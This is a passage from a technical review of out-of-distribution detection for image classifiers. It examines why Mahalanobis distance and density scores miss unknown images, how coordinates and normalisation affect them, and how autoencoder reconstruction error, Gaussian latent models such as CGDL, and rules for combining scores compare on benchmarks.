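To measure the effect of the second cause, irrelevant directions, they applied PCA to the known and unknown features together. They recomputed the Mahalanobis distance from the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 components and kept the number of components that gave the best AUROC. For example, if the AUROC is 0.75 for the plain distance, 0.87 with the chosen components and 0.93 for the linear classifier, then irrelevant directions account for 0.12 of the error, indistinguishable features for 0.07, and other causes for 0.06.

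Choosing the components raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. On the vision transformers, it closed nearly the whole gap between the plain distance and the linear classifier, so most of the avoidable error there came from directions that only added noise. But some of the gain may not depend on knowing the unknown images, since *A Systematic Analysis* found that projecting features onto their main components often helps even when only known images determine those components.

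Neither measurement can be used as a detector, because both require examples of the unknown images it is meant to detect. The choice of components also transfers badly to other unknown images. On one of the transformers, the 32 components that worked best for detecting ImageNet-OOD made detection of textures and iNaturalist images significantly worse. Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are designed to discount uninformative directions using only known images. On the transformers, with ImageNet-OOD as the unknown data, they performed negligibly better than the plain distance or worse.

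### Whether a linear classifier sets the limit

A nonlinear detector can separate known from unknown images where a linear classifier fails, so Li and colleagues go too far when they treat the linear classifier as a proxy for the best possible detector and call its remaining error irreducible. Suppose a single feature has mean 0 and variance 1 for known images, while half of the unknown images lie near −10 and half near 10. A linear classifier can only rank images by increasing or decreasing feature value, so its AUROC is about 0.5, but the squared distance from 0 separates the two groups almost perfectly.

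A linear classifier is optimal when the known and unknown features each form one Gaussian with the same covariance. ImageNet features form about 1,000 clusters, and unknown features may lie between them. The linear classifier's AUROC is therefore a lower bound on the best AUROC that any score based on these features could reach, and a different score may avoid some of the measured error.

There is stronger evidence for the other finding, that a distance can miss information the features contain. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) compared a linear classifier trained on known and unknown images with two scores fitted to known images only, the Mahalanobis distance and the distance to the nearest training examples. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the unknown data, the linear classifier had an AUROC of 0.953, while the better of the two distance scores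 had 0.635.

Ren and colleagues' simulation showed that such a gap can arise when random variation in the many other features hides a shift in the one informative feature. Balachandran states formally that the distance depends on the size of a shift, measured in standard deviations, but not on its direction.

Balachandran also showed by experiment that features can be easy to separate with labels and still have high density. In 20 tests, the "unknown" images came from classes used both to train the network and to fit the scores. The linear classifier separated these classes from the rest almost perfectly, with AUROCs between 0.96 and 1.00. The better of the two distance scores reached only 0.25 to 0.78, because the features lay where the fitted density was high. Refitting the scores without those classes, while leaving the network unchanged, raised the range to 0.81 to 1.00.

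### Low density is not the same as being unknown

Song, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*, define an out-of-distribution example as one with low density under the known data. Under that definition, a density score identifies such examples correctly as long as the density estimate is accurate. Open-set recognition instead defines unknowns by class, so a dog is unknown to a classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks even if its features fall where the known data is dense.

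Let $p$ be the density of known inputs, $q$ the density of unknown ones and $\pi$ the share of inputs that are unknown. Bayes' rule gives the odds that an input is unknown:

$$\frac{P(\text{unknown}\mid x)}{P(\text{known}\mid x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

A density score depends only on the known-data density $p$, not on the unknown-data density $q$. Li and colleagues illustrate the consequence with known data from $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ and unknown data from $\mathcal{N}(2,1)$, for which the ratio $p(x)/q(x)$ is $e^{2-2x}$.

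| Input | Density if known | Density if unknown | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.054 | 0.0001 | 403 to 1 for known |
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.242 | even |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.399 | 7.4 to 1 for unknown |

The inputs −2 and 2 have the same density under the known data, so a density score cannot distinguish them. If known and unknown inputs are equally common, −2 is almost certainly known and 1 is equally likely to be either, yet the density score ranks −2 as less familiar than 1. The exact known density gives an AUROC of 0.855 here, while the density ratio gives 0.921.

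A badly wrong model can detect these unknown inputs as well as the ratio does. If the model of the known data is $\mathcal{N}(\mu,1)$, moving $\mu$ towards $-\infty$ makes it rank larger values of $x$ as less familiar, which is the correct order here. Li and colleagues use this to show that the best density model need not be the best detector. But the distorted model works only because the unknown inputs happen to lie to the right of the known data. If they came from $\mathcal{N}(-2,1)$ instead, its AUROC would be 0.079, while the accurate density would still give 0.855. For a developer who knows nothing about the unknown inputs, the accurate density is a reasonable hedge.

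A density score in effect assumes that unknown features are spread evenly over the whole space, because ranking inputs by the density of known features, $p$, is the same as ranking them by the ratio $p/q$ when the density of unknown features, $q$, is constant. The relative Mahalanobis distance does use a ratio, but Ren and colleagues fit its second density to the known images too, so that density does not describe unknown images.

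An accurate density can also reflect differences that are irrelevant to the task. Li and colleagues imagine known data with 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. If cats and dogs are equally common, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed. A model that captures every breed accurately would assign a typical dog a much lower density than a typical cat, and this difference doesn't help detect other animals.

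An alternative is to reject atypical inputs, even if their density is high. Nearly every sample from a standard Gaussian with 512 features has a length close to 22.6, so a test based on length would reject the origin, where the density is highest. A test based on the average of the 512 coordinates would accept the origin, because the average there is 0 and ordinary samples also have averages close to 0. Li and colleagues conclude that choosing among such tests is somewhat arbitrary without knowing which differences matter.

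### Density depends on the coordinates

Densities also change when the same inputs are described by different numbers. If $y = f(x)$ for an invertible function $f$ of one variable, then

$$p_Y(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

Stretching a region of feature space lowers its density, and compressing it raises the density. Suppose a feature $x$ lies between 0 and 1 and has density $2x$ for known images. The density is 0.2 at $x = 0.1$ and 1.8 at $x = 0.9$, so the second value looks more familiar. The network could output $x^2$ or $x^4$ instead without losing any information, but the densities would change. With $x^2$, the density is 1 everywhere, so the two values look equally familiar. With $x^4$, the densities are 50 and about 0.62, so the first value looks far more familiar.

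Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that whether an input is anomalous should not depend on the choice of coordinates. They prove that an invertible change of coordinates can give the inputs almost any ranking by density. It can also make the density uniform, so that density no longer distinguishes any input from the rest. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives a two-dimensional example in which each background coordinate follows $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ and each signal coordinate follows $\mathcal{N}(1,1)$. Replacing each coordinate by its percentile under the background distribution makes the background uniform, which leaves no region of low background density in which to search for the signal.

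Gaussian features would not solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh show that, in two or more dimensions, a continuous invertible map can swap the densities of a familiar point and an unfamiliar one without changing the overall distribution. The features of a class could therefore pass every test for a Gaussian, and unknown images could still have a high density.

These maps are contrived, and Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that developers rarely design inputs to mislead a density score. The proofs show that density works only in suitable coordinates, but not that the features of trained classifiers are unsuitable. Some coordinate changes, such as rotating the features or rescaling them individually, do not affect the Mahalanobis distance because the fitted covariance changes to match.

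Non-linear changes affect the results in practice. When Janiak and colleagues divided each feature vector by its length raised to a power $\beta$, the results depended heavily on $\beta$. The original vector can be recovered for every $\beta$ except 1, so lost information cannot explain the differences among those other values. The differences may come partly from how well a Gaussian fits each version, since the researchers refitted the model for each $\beta$.

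The ratio $q/p$ avoids the problem because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor. But it requires a guess about how unknown inputs are distributed, and Le Lan and Dinh recommend stating that guess openly instead of hiding it in the choice of features.

### Better fit and better detection

Another experiment by Li and colleagues seems to contradict the case for feature normalisation. They modelled the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50 with one Gaussian per class and a shared covariance, then moved the covariance step by step towards the identity matrix. The likelihood of known test images fell, as expected when the model fits worse, but the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose at every step. Müller and Hein, by contrast, found that normalising the features usually improves both the Gaussian fit and detection.

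"Fit" means different things in the two results. Li and colleagues kept the features and changed the model, so they could compare likelihoods. Müller and Hein normalised the features and refitted the model, and their evidence of a better fit was that the classes then had more similar covariances and were closer to Gaussian. Likelihoods before and after normalisation would not be comparable, because they are densities in different coordinates.

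The weight that the score gives to each feature also explains the experiment with the identity matrix. With that covariance, the score becomes the squared Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean, which gives more weight than the Mahalanobis distance to directions in which known features vary widely. Suppose one feature has a variance of 25 and 99 others have a variance of 1, and unknown images differ by 3 standard deviations in the wide feature. This adds 9 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, whose standard deviation among known images is about 14. It adds 225 to the squared Euclidean distance, whose standard deviation is about 38. The Euclidean distance is therefore much better at detecting these images, even though the Mahalanobis distance uses the correct covariance.

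If the unknown images differed by 3 standard deviations in a narrow feature instead, both distances would rise by 9, and the Mahalanobis distance would be the better score. Kamoi and Kobayashi's CIFAR-10 network apparently resembles this case, since the Mahalanobis distance did better than the Euclidean one on house numbers. We can't tell which case applies from how well a covariance fits the known images.

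Balachandran found similarly mixed results on another kind of input, 77 numbers that record how a transformer's output changes when parts of the network are switched off. Moving the covariance towards the identity raised AUROC in most tests, by up to 0.08, but the full covariance did slightly better in a minority. Another cause was that the smallest variances were hard to estimate, and dividing by them magnified the errors.

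Li and colleagues' findings are thus compatible with Müller and Hein's. Li and colleagues' result covers one network and one set of unknown images, so it does not justify preferring the identity matrix in general.

### Whether stronger networks supply the missing features

A natural response to the dog experiment is to train a better classifier, and Vaze and colleagues made the influential case for this in 2021. Besides running small-scale tests, they compared ImageNet classifiers on 1,000 unknown categories close to the known ones and 1,000 distant from them. Across different architectures, accuracy on the known classes correlated with AUROC at 0.88 for the close categories and 0.63 for the distant ones. Among ResNets alone, both correlations were at least 0.99.

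Their explanation is that more accurate classifiers tend to be better calibrated, so low confidence is a more reliable sign that something is wrong. But calibration is defined on the known classes, so it does not guarantee low confidence on unknown inputs.

With modern training methods, a more accurate network is not necessarily better at detecting unknown images. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 scores on 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet in different ways. Among networks up to the original network's accuracy of 76.2%, the more accurate ones tended to detect unknown images better, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Among networks above that accuracy, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.08.

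Most of the networks below 76.2% were trained to resist adversarial images, so the rising part of the curve may have little bearing on ordinary classifiers. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline above 76.2% to heavy regularisation (such as training on blends of two images), which compresses the features. Detection worsened most for scores that use the classifier's outputs or specific activation patterns, and was more stable for scores based on the geometry of the features.

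Training on more varied images should help more directly than higher accuracy does, because a network that has learned to represent many kinds of object is more likely to have the features that distinguish a new one. Müller and Hein, using the normalised Mahalanobis distance, measured an FPR95 of 43.0% on NINCO for a ConvNeXtV2-L trained on ImageNet alone. The same architecture had an FPR95 of 18.4% when pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k, although its accuracy rose only from 86.1% to 88.2%.

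Part of such a gain can come from pretraining on the unknown classes. Vaze and colleagues noticed that a vision transformer detected unknowns better than its accuracy predicted, and that its pretraining data had included the supposedly unseen categories. ImageNet-OOD consists entirely of images from ImageNet-21k, and Li and colleagues saw a sudden jump in AUROC for networks pretrained on that collection, with almost no difference in accuracy. This exposure helps a deployed system if the pretraining data cover the objects it will meet, but it also makes the benchmark result overstate how well the network would detect something entirely new.

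Li and colleagues also repeated their breakdown of errors on 12 networks of increasing size. The largest, the ViT-G/14 version of DINOv2, learned from internet-scale data without labels. On ImageNet-OOD, the error from indistinguishable features shrank slowly with scale and was still above 5% for this network. Some of that error may be reducible, given the limits of a linear classifier.

On every network, the best of six standard scores, including the Mahalanobis distance and ViM, had a lower AUROC than the linear classifier. Using the unknown images to choose the components closed much of this gap. Larger networks therefore supply many of the missing features, but a detector fitted only to known images still has no way to identify which of them separate known from unknown.

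### Whether an autoencoder on pixels escapes the objection

An autoencoder trained on pixels avoids part of the objection because its input has not passed through a classifier and still contains whatever distinguishes a dog from a cat in the photograph. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) attributes consistent failures of anomaly detectors to novel features that a pretrained network captures poorly. It recommends adding such features to the model, and pixels are an obvious place to look for them.

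Even when the input contains the information needed to detect an unknown, the score may not reflect it. For example, an autoencoder that has learned to reconstruct the fur, eyes and ears of cats may well reconstruct a dog too. Irrelevant directions are also a bigger problem in pixel space, because most of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image describe the background, lighting and position of the object.

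Reconstruction error depends on the choice of coordinates even more than the Mahalanobis distance does. Doubling the scale of the red channel quadruples that channel's contribution to the error for the same reconstruction, but would not change the Mahalanobis distance.

Replacing reconstruction error with a proper density over pixels does not reliably help. Song and colleagues trained RealNVP, a network that computes exact likelihoods, on CIFAR-10. It encoded CIFAR-10 test images at 3.48 bits per pixel value but house numbers from SVHN at only 2.44, so it assigned the unknown images a much higher likelihood. Li and colleagues trained RealNVP networks of several sizes on faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. As the likelihood of the faces improved, the AUROC first rose and then fell.

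## Experiments that take both scores from one network

A pixel autoencoder and a Gaussian model fitted to a classifier's features differ in more than the score, because they use different networks and only the classifier learned from labels. Developers can instead get both scores from one autoencoder by measuring its reconstruction error and fitting a Gaussian model to its latent codes. Both scores then depend on the same weights and training images, so a difference in detection is more likely to come from the scores themselves.

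Some bias remains, because the training loss can favour either score. An ordinary autoencoder is not trained to give its codes a Gaussian distribution, which puts the Gaussian score at a disadvantage. Reconstruction error is at a disadvantage when the network is trained mainly to classify, because the loss then puts little weight on reconstructing well. The scores also use different information, since the error compares pixels and the Gaussian score uses only the code.

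### Autoencoders trained on a single digit

In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) trained autoencoders on one MNIST digit at a time and treated the other nine as unknown. They trained 100 autoencoders, one for each digit at each of ten code lengths, from 2 to 798 numbers. They had noticed that some unknown digits had smaller errors than about half of the known ones. Their explanation, which matches the linear case, is that the decoder can produce something close to the unknown image, but only from a code far from those of the training images.

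They therefore add the distance of the code to the error:

$$S(x) = \frac{\sqrt{D(z)}}{s_D} + \frac{\ell(x, \hat{x})}{s_\ell}$$

$D(z)$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the code to the mean training code, and $\ell$ is the reconstruction loss. The divisors $s_D$ and $s_\ell$ are the standard deviations of the two terms on held-out known images, so setting the weights requires no unknown images. Each autoencoder has only one known class and therefore one Gaussian, so the experiment does not test a separate Gaussian for each class, which Denouden and colleagues left to future work.

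Dividing each term by its standard deviation makes unusual codes easier to detect. Under probabilistic PCA, the full Mahalanobis distance is also the sum of a code term and an error term, but the error term covers many more directions. With 784 pixels and a code of 16 numbers, a shift of 5 standard deviations in one code direction adds 25 to a total whose standard deviation is about 40, so it would be hard to notice. The code term alone has a standard deviation of only about 5.7. If both terms are first rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1, the same shift raises their sum by about three of the sum's standard deviations.

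The table averages the FPR95 over the ten digits. The study seems to use the reversed convention that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues warn about, since its precision–recall figures are possible only if the unknown images are the positives. Under this convention, FPR95 is the share of *known* images wrongly rejected when the threshold catches 95% of the unknown ones, so lower is still better.

| Code length | Error alone | Error plus distance |
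|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.6% | 38.3% |
| 4 | 52.4% | 30.6% |
| 8 | 57.6% | 30.8% |
| 16 | 62.9% | 23.4% |
| 32 | 74.6% | 20.6% |
| 64 | 77.9% | 18.8% |
| 128 | 80.4% | 34.0% |
| 256 | 79.1% | 56.0% |
| 512 | 87.7% | 70.9% |
| 798 | 83.5% | 73.5% |

Reconstruction error alone worked best with a code of 4 numbers, while error combined with distance worked best with 64. A longer code lets the decoder reconstruct unknown digits more accurately, which makes the error less useful for detecting them. But it also retains more of what makes those digits unusual, which the distance can capture.

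For the digit 2, adding the distance lowered the FPR95 from 47.4% to 33.5% with 4 numbers and from 100% to 26.3% with 16. With 16 numbers, the error alone still had an AUROC of 0.827, but its FPR95 was 100% because at least 5% of the unknown digits had smaller errors than practically every 2. These digits were probably 1s, which make up about an eighth of the unknown digits and which Yoon and colleagues also found easy to reconstruct. When 1 was the known digit, the error alone had an FPR95 below 1% at every length, and adding the distance raised it slightly.

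The combination had a lower FPR95 than the error alone for 88 of the 100 autoencoders and a higher AUROC for 75. Its worst failure was on the digit 5 with a code of 2 numbers, where the FPR95 was 27.2% for the error alone and 65.6% for the combination. Presumably many unknown digits had codes close to those of the 5s, so the distance added mostly noise. With a code of 32 numbers, the combination's FPR95 on the same digit was 20.2%, lower than the error alone achieved at any code length. But a developer without unknown images to test on would not know to choose 32.

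The decline beyond 64 numbers probably has to do with the architecture. The layer before the code holds only 98 numbers (two maps of 7 × 7), so a code longer than 98 cannot carry more information. If the step from that layer to the code is linear, the covariance matrix of such a code has no inverse.

Denouden and colleagues show results for the distance by itself only for the digit 0. Their tables therefore show that combining the distance with the reconstruction error improves detection, but not which of the two is better.

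### A learned density over the codes

Abati, Porrello and colleagues (2018), in *Latent Space Autoregression for Novelty Detection*, do report each score separately. They also train on one class at a time, but they estimate density with a second network instead of a Gaussian. This network predicts each number in the code from the numbers before it, by assigning probabilities to 100 intervals. When they tried Gaussians for these predictions, they found numerical instability and little improvement. The autoencoder and the density network train together, so the encoder learns codes that are useful to the decoder and easy to predict.

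The combined score is the sum of the two scores after they are rescaled using known images. The table gives AUROC for two image datasets and three video datasets (two from surveillance cameras and one from driving).

| Data | Reconstruction error | Likelihood of the code | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.949 | 0.926 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.603 | 0.627 | 0.641 |
| UCSD Ped2 (surveillance) | 0.909 | 0.933 | 0.954 |
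| ShanghaiTech (surveillance) | 0.726 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| DR(eye)VE (driving) | 0.863 | 0.917 | 0.926 |

The likelihood was better than the reconstruction error on three datasets and worse on two. Their sum was best on all but ShanghaiTech, where it fell short by only 0.001. On CIFAR-10, the only set of varied photographs, even the sum performed poorly.

Training the autoencoder and density network together may also have made reconstruction error a better detection score. A denoising autoencoder with the same architecture but no density network had an AUROC of 0.942 on MNIST and 0.590 on CIFAR-10, slightly below the 0.949 and 0.603 in the table. Zhou pursues a similar aim without a density model, by compressing the code so far that the codes of known images fill nearly all of the latent space, leaving little room for unusual codes.

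### CGDL: a Gaussian for each class

Open-set recognition needs several known classes and a label for each accepted image. The 2025 review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* describes class-specific Gaussians as the step after C2AE's class-conditioned decoder. The main example is CGDL, which Sun, Yang and colleagues presented in *Conditional Gaussian Distribution Learning for Open Set Recognition* (2020).

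CGDL is a variational autoencoder with a classifier attached to its 32-number code. An ordinary variational autoencoder pulls every code towards the same standard Gaussian. CGDL instead pulls the codes of class $k$ towards $\mathcal{N}(\mu_k, I)$, a Gaussian whose mean the network learns for that class. Training minimises

$$L_{\text{reconstruction}} + \beta L_{\text{KL}} + 100\, L_{\text{classification}}$$

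where $L_{\text{KL}}$ measures the mismatch with the class Gaussians and $\beta$ rises from 0 to 1 during training. The factor of 100 does not by itself show which term dominates, because the terms have different scales, but it clearly gives classification a strong pull on the code.

The network also has a ladder architecture, which passes information between the encoder and decoder at several depths. At each depth, the encoder and decoder each produce a mean and a variance, and the network averages the means, giving more weight to the one with the smaller variance. If the encoder's mean is 4 with variance 1 and the decoder's is 0 with variance 3, the combined mean is 3. Sun and colleagues added the ladder because deep variational autoencoders tend to lose image details.

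After training, they fit a new Gaussian to the codes of each class, with a separate variance for each of the 32 numbers. If $r_j$ is the deviation of the $j$-th number from the class mean, in standard deviations, and $N$ is a standard Gaussian variable, their score for class $k$ is

$$P_k = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{32} \Pr(|N| \le r_j)$$

CGDL rejects an image if $P_k$ is below 0.5 for every class, or if its reconstruction error exceeds a threshold that accepts 95% of the training images. Otherwise it returns the classifier's label.

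Taken literally, the Gaussian half of this rule is very lenient. If one of a code's 32 numbers equals its class mean, the product is zero and $P_k$ is 1, however far the other 31 are from their means. A code that is 2 standard deviations from the mean in all 32 numbers has a $P_k$ of about 0.77, so CGDL would accept it. Its squared Mahalanobis distance would be 128, compared with an average of 32 for known images. If the codes of known images were really Gaussian, this half would reject almost none of them, while the error threshold would reject about 5%.

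To test the components, Sun and colleagues took 15 classes of CIFAR-100 as known and between 15 and 85 others as unknown. They measured the macro F1, counting "unknown" as a class:

- Rejecting images with a low softmax probability gave weak results, which fell quickly as the number of unknown classes grew.
- Without the ladder, replacing the softmax probability with the Gaussian score made no visible difference.
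- With the ladder, the Gaussian score did clearly better.
- With the ladder, reconstruction error alone did worst of all.
- With the ladder, using both scores did slightly better than the Gaussian score alone.

This is the most direct comparison of the two scores in an open-set system, but it leaves it unclear which score is better. F1 depends on the threshold, which was set differently for each score. The error threshold came from training images, which a network usually reconstructs better than new ones, so it probably rejected more than 5% of known test images. Reporting an AUROC for each score would have avoided this problem. The ladder may also have made the error less useful, since a decoder that receives details from the encoder could reconstruct unknown images better too. The ablation does not test the error without the ladder.

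The Gaussian score's success is a little surprising, because the formula should detect an unknown image only if nearly every number in its code is unusual. Either the unknown images had such codes, or the experiments used a different calculation.

### An adversarial version reverses the ranking

*Open Set Recognition with Conditional Probabilistic Generative Models*, by Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), extends the same group's method to an adversarial autoencoder. A discriminator network learns to distinguish the encoder's output from Gaussian samples, while the encoder learns to produce output that the discriminator misclassifies. The system then shifts this output towards a different centre for each class. Training alternates between phases, one of which only reduces the reconstruction error.

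In this version, rejecting images by their reconstruction error gave a much higher F1 than rejecting them by softmax probability, while the Gaussian score gave only a slightly higher one. As before, using both scores worked best. Sun and colleagues suggest that the separate phase lets the decoder learn to reconstruct properly, whereas in the original version the reconstruction loss competes with the other two losses.

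This seems plausible, though other things changed as well. The adversarial version has no ladder, and its ablation apparently used MNIST digits with handwritten letters as the unknown images, instead of CIFAR-100 photographs. Better evidence comes from a test of both versions on CIFAR-10, with animals as known classes and vehicles as unknown. The reconstruction errors of known and unknown images overlapped less in the adversarial version, and its F1 was 0.697 compared with 0.655. But the known classes also formed tighter clusters, so the higher F1 can't be attributed to reconstruction error alone.

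The following table gives the F1 scores of both versions and C2AE when all CIFAR-10 classes are known. The unknown images are ImageNet objects and LSUN scenes, cropped or shrunk to the size of CIFAR-10 images.

| Method | ImageNet, cropped | ImageNet, shrunk | LSUN, cropped | LSUN, shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2AE | 0.837 | 0.826 | 0.783 | 0.801 |
| CGDL | 0.840 | 0.832 | 0.806 | 0.812 |
| Adversarial version | 0.793 | 0.830 | 0.820 | 0.865 |

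CGDL's lead over C2AE ranges from 0.003 to 0.023. On other tests, CGDL's F1 had a standard deviation of 0.013 to 0.055 across five choices of known classes, so the smaller differences here could easily be due to chance. The systems also differ in their networks, losses and thresholds, so even a large gap would not show that Gaussian codes are better than reconstruction error. On the harder test that splits CIFAR-10 into six known and four unknown classes, CGDL scored 0.655, below CROSR's 0.668.

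### Whether separate reconstruction weakens the code

CROSR keeps one set of numbers for classification and another for reconstruction, then joins them. Cao, Luo and Klabjan (2020), in *Open-Set Recognition with Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, argue that this dilutes the representation, because the reconstruction part hardly separates the known classes. They instead train their network to produce a single set for both purposes. In their model, each class can have several Gaussian clusters, which suits a class such as "vehicles" that contains both cars and trucks.

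Their system does not use either of the two scores to reject images. It uses the plain distance from the code to the nearest cluster centre, or the ratio

$$U = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest centre}}{\text{average distance to the other centres}}$$

A code at distance 2 from the nearest centre and an average of 8 from the others has a $U$ of 0.25. A code between the clusters, at distance 5 from the nearest centre and an average of 6 from the others, has a $U$ of 0.83. MahaVar later used a similar idea.

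Across four experiments, the average F1 of Cao and colleagues' system was 29.5% higher than CROSR's in relative terms. The relative gain was 3.9% on small pictures of clothing and 61.3% on CIFAR-10 with six known classes. Cao and colleagues chose the thresholds for both systems using validation images that included the unknown classes used in the test, which a developer could not do in practice.

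The evidence for dilution is weak. It consists mainly of two-dimensional plots in which CROSR's reconstruction numbers do not group by class. Numbers that do not separate the known classes can still help detect unknown ones, as the low-variance components did in Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiment. In CROSR's own tests, adding the reconstruction numbers to the distance improved F1. For the CIFAR-10 experiments, Cao and colleagues pretrained the encoder on the known classes and then froze it, so the largest gain cannot come from learning reconstruction and clustering together unless the pretraining already included both.

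### Recent comparisons on larger images

The image experiments described so far all used pictures of 28 or 32 pixels a side. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat them on ImageNet with a decoder that rebuilds pixels and a Gaussian for each class. The closest comparison is on medical images, where Di Salvo and colleagues compute every score from the features of one frozen vision transformer. The scores include the reconstruction error of a small autoencoder, the normalised Mahalanobis distance with class means, and their own MaRS, which is the Mahalanobis distance of the autoencoder's residual. The table gives AUROC.

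| Unknown or shifted images | Autoencoder error | Mahalanobis, normalised | MaRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue cells, different scanner | 0.865 | 0.926 | 0.934 |
| Tissue cells, other cancers and species | 0.778 | 0.838 | 0.834 |
| Cells from unrelated medical tests | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Chest X-rays of children | 0.927 | 0.931 | 0.940 |
| Other kinds of skin lesion | 0.509 | 0.572 | 0.592 |
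| Average | 0.816 | 0.853 | 0.860 |

The Mahalanobis distance beat the autoencoder error in every row. However, the error of a plain PCA subspace did almost as well as the Mahalanobis distance, averaging 0.850 without using labels. The weakness therefore seems to lie in this particular autoencoder and its score rather than in reconstruction generally. Di Salvo and colleagues argue against weighting all directions equally. They support this with one of the cell tests, in which the ratio of unknown to known residuals was 1.64 times as large in the low-variance directions as in the others.

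Two of the five tests, the different scanner and the children's X-rays, involve covariate shift. An open-set system should accept those images, so a high AUROC on these tests is not obviously an advantage. On skin lesions, the clearest case of new classes, none of the scores worked well.

*World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) compares scores from a model that predicts what an inspection robot will observe. The Mahalanobis distance detected all the unfamiliar recordings at every threshold, while reconstruction error was one of the two worst scores. But the distance tended to overfit its calibration recordings. Overfitting can make a detector reject new but ordinary recordings too, so the perfect detection rate is weaker evidence that the distance works well. The model's error in predicting its own code was more reliable, with over 90% accuracy.

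### When combining the scores helps

CGDL rejects an image if either score is too high, while Denouden et al. and Abati et al. add the two scores. Rejecting on either score always catches at least as many unknown images as using one score with the same threshold, but it can also add false rejections. If each threshold rejects 5% of known images, the two together reject between 5% and 10%, depending on how much the rejected images overlap. If the scores are independent, they reject 9.75%. To bring this back to 5%, each threshold has to accept about 97.5% of known images, so each score catches fewer unknown ones.

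Suppose both scores follow a standard Gaussian on known images and are independent. In the first three rows of the table, unknown images raise the Gaussian score by 2, and the rows differ only in how unknown images affect the reconstruction error. In the last row, half of the unknown images raise only the Gaussian score and the other half raise only the error, in both cases by 4. Each entry is the share of unknown images the whole system rejects when it accepts 95% of known ones.

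| Effect of unknown images | Gaussian score alone | Reject on either | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rises by 1.5 | 63.9% | 67.5% | 79.7% |
| Error does not change | 63.9% | 53.0% | 40.9% |
| Error falls by 1 | 63.9% | 51.9% | 17.4% |
| Each half raises one score by 4 | 52.0% | 98.0% | 88.2% |

Adding the scores works best when most unknown images raise both moderately, while rejecting an image when either score is high works best when different unknown images raise different scores. If the reconstruction error doesn't help separate known from unknown images, both rules do worse than the Gaussian score alone. If the unknown images are plain ones that the autoencoder reconstructs unusually well, their low error offsets much of the Gaussian score, and the sum performs badly. The either-score rule performs much better in this case because a high Gaussian score is enough to reject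 an image, whatever its error.

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (Novello, Prudent and colleagues, 2024) tested several combination rules on 28 scores for trained classifiers. One is a majority vote in which ties count as "unknown", so with two scores it rejects an image if either score exceeds its cut-off. Another computes the share of known images that score no higher than the test image on *both* scores, and rejects the image if that share is too large. If the scores are independent, a cut-off of about 0.70 accepts 95% of known images. An image at the 85th percentile of both scores has a share of 0.72, so this rule rejects it. An image that exceeds every known image on one score but is at the median of the other has a share of only 0.50, so the rule accepts it. The vote would accept the first image and reject the second.

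The best pair of scores raised AUROC on far unknowns by 0.012 to 0.034, depending on the dataset and the rule. On near unknowns, the change ranged from a loss of 0.005 to a gain of 0.017. Novello and colleagues chose the pairs using images from the same unknown datasets as the test, so a developer without such images should expect smaller gains. They also chose combinations using substitute unknown images, and many of those still beat the individual scores.
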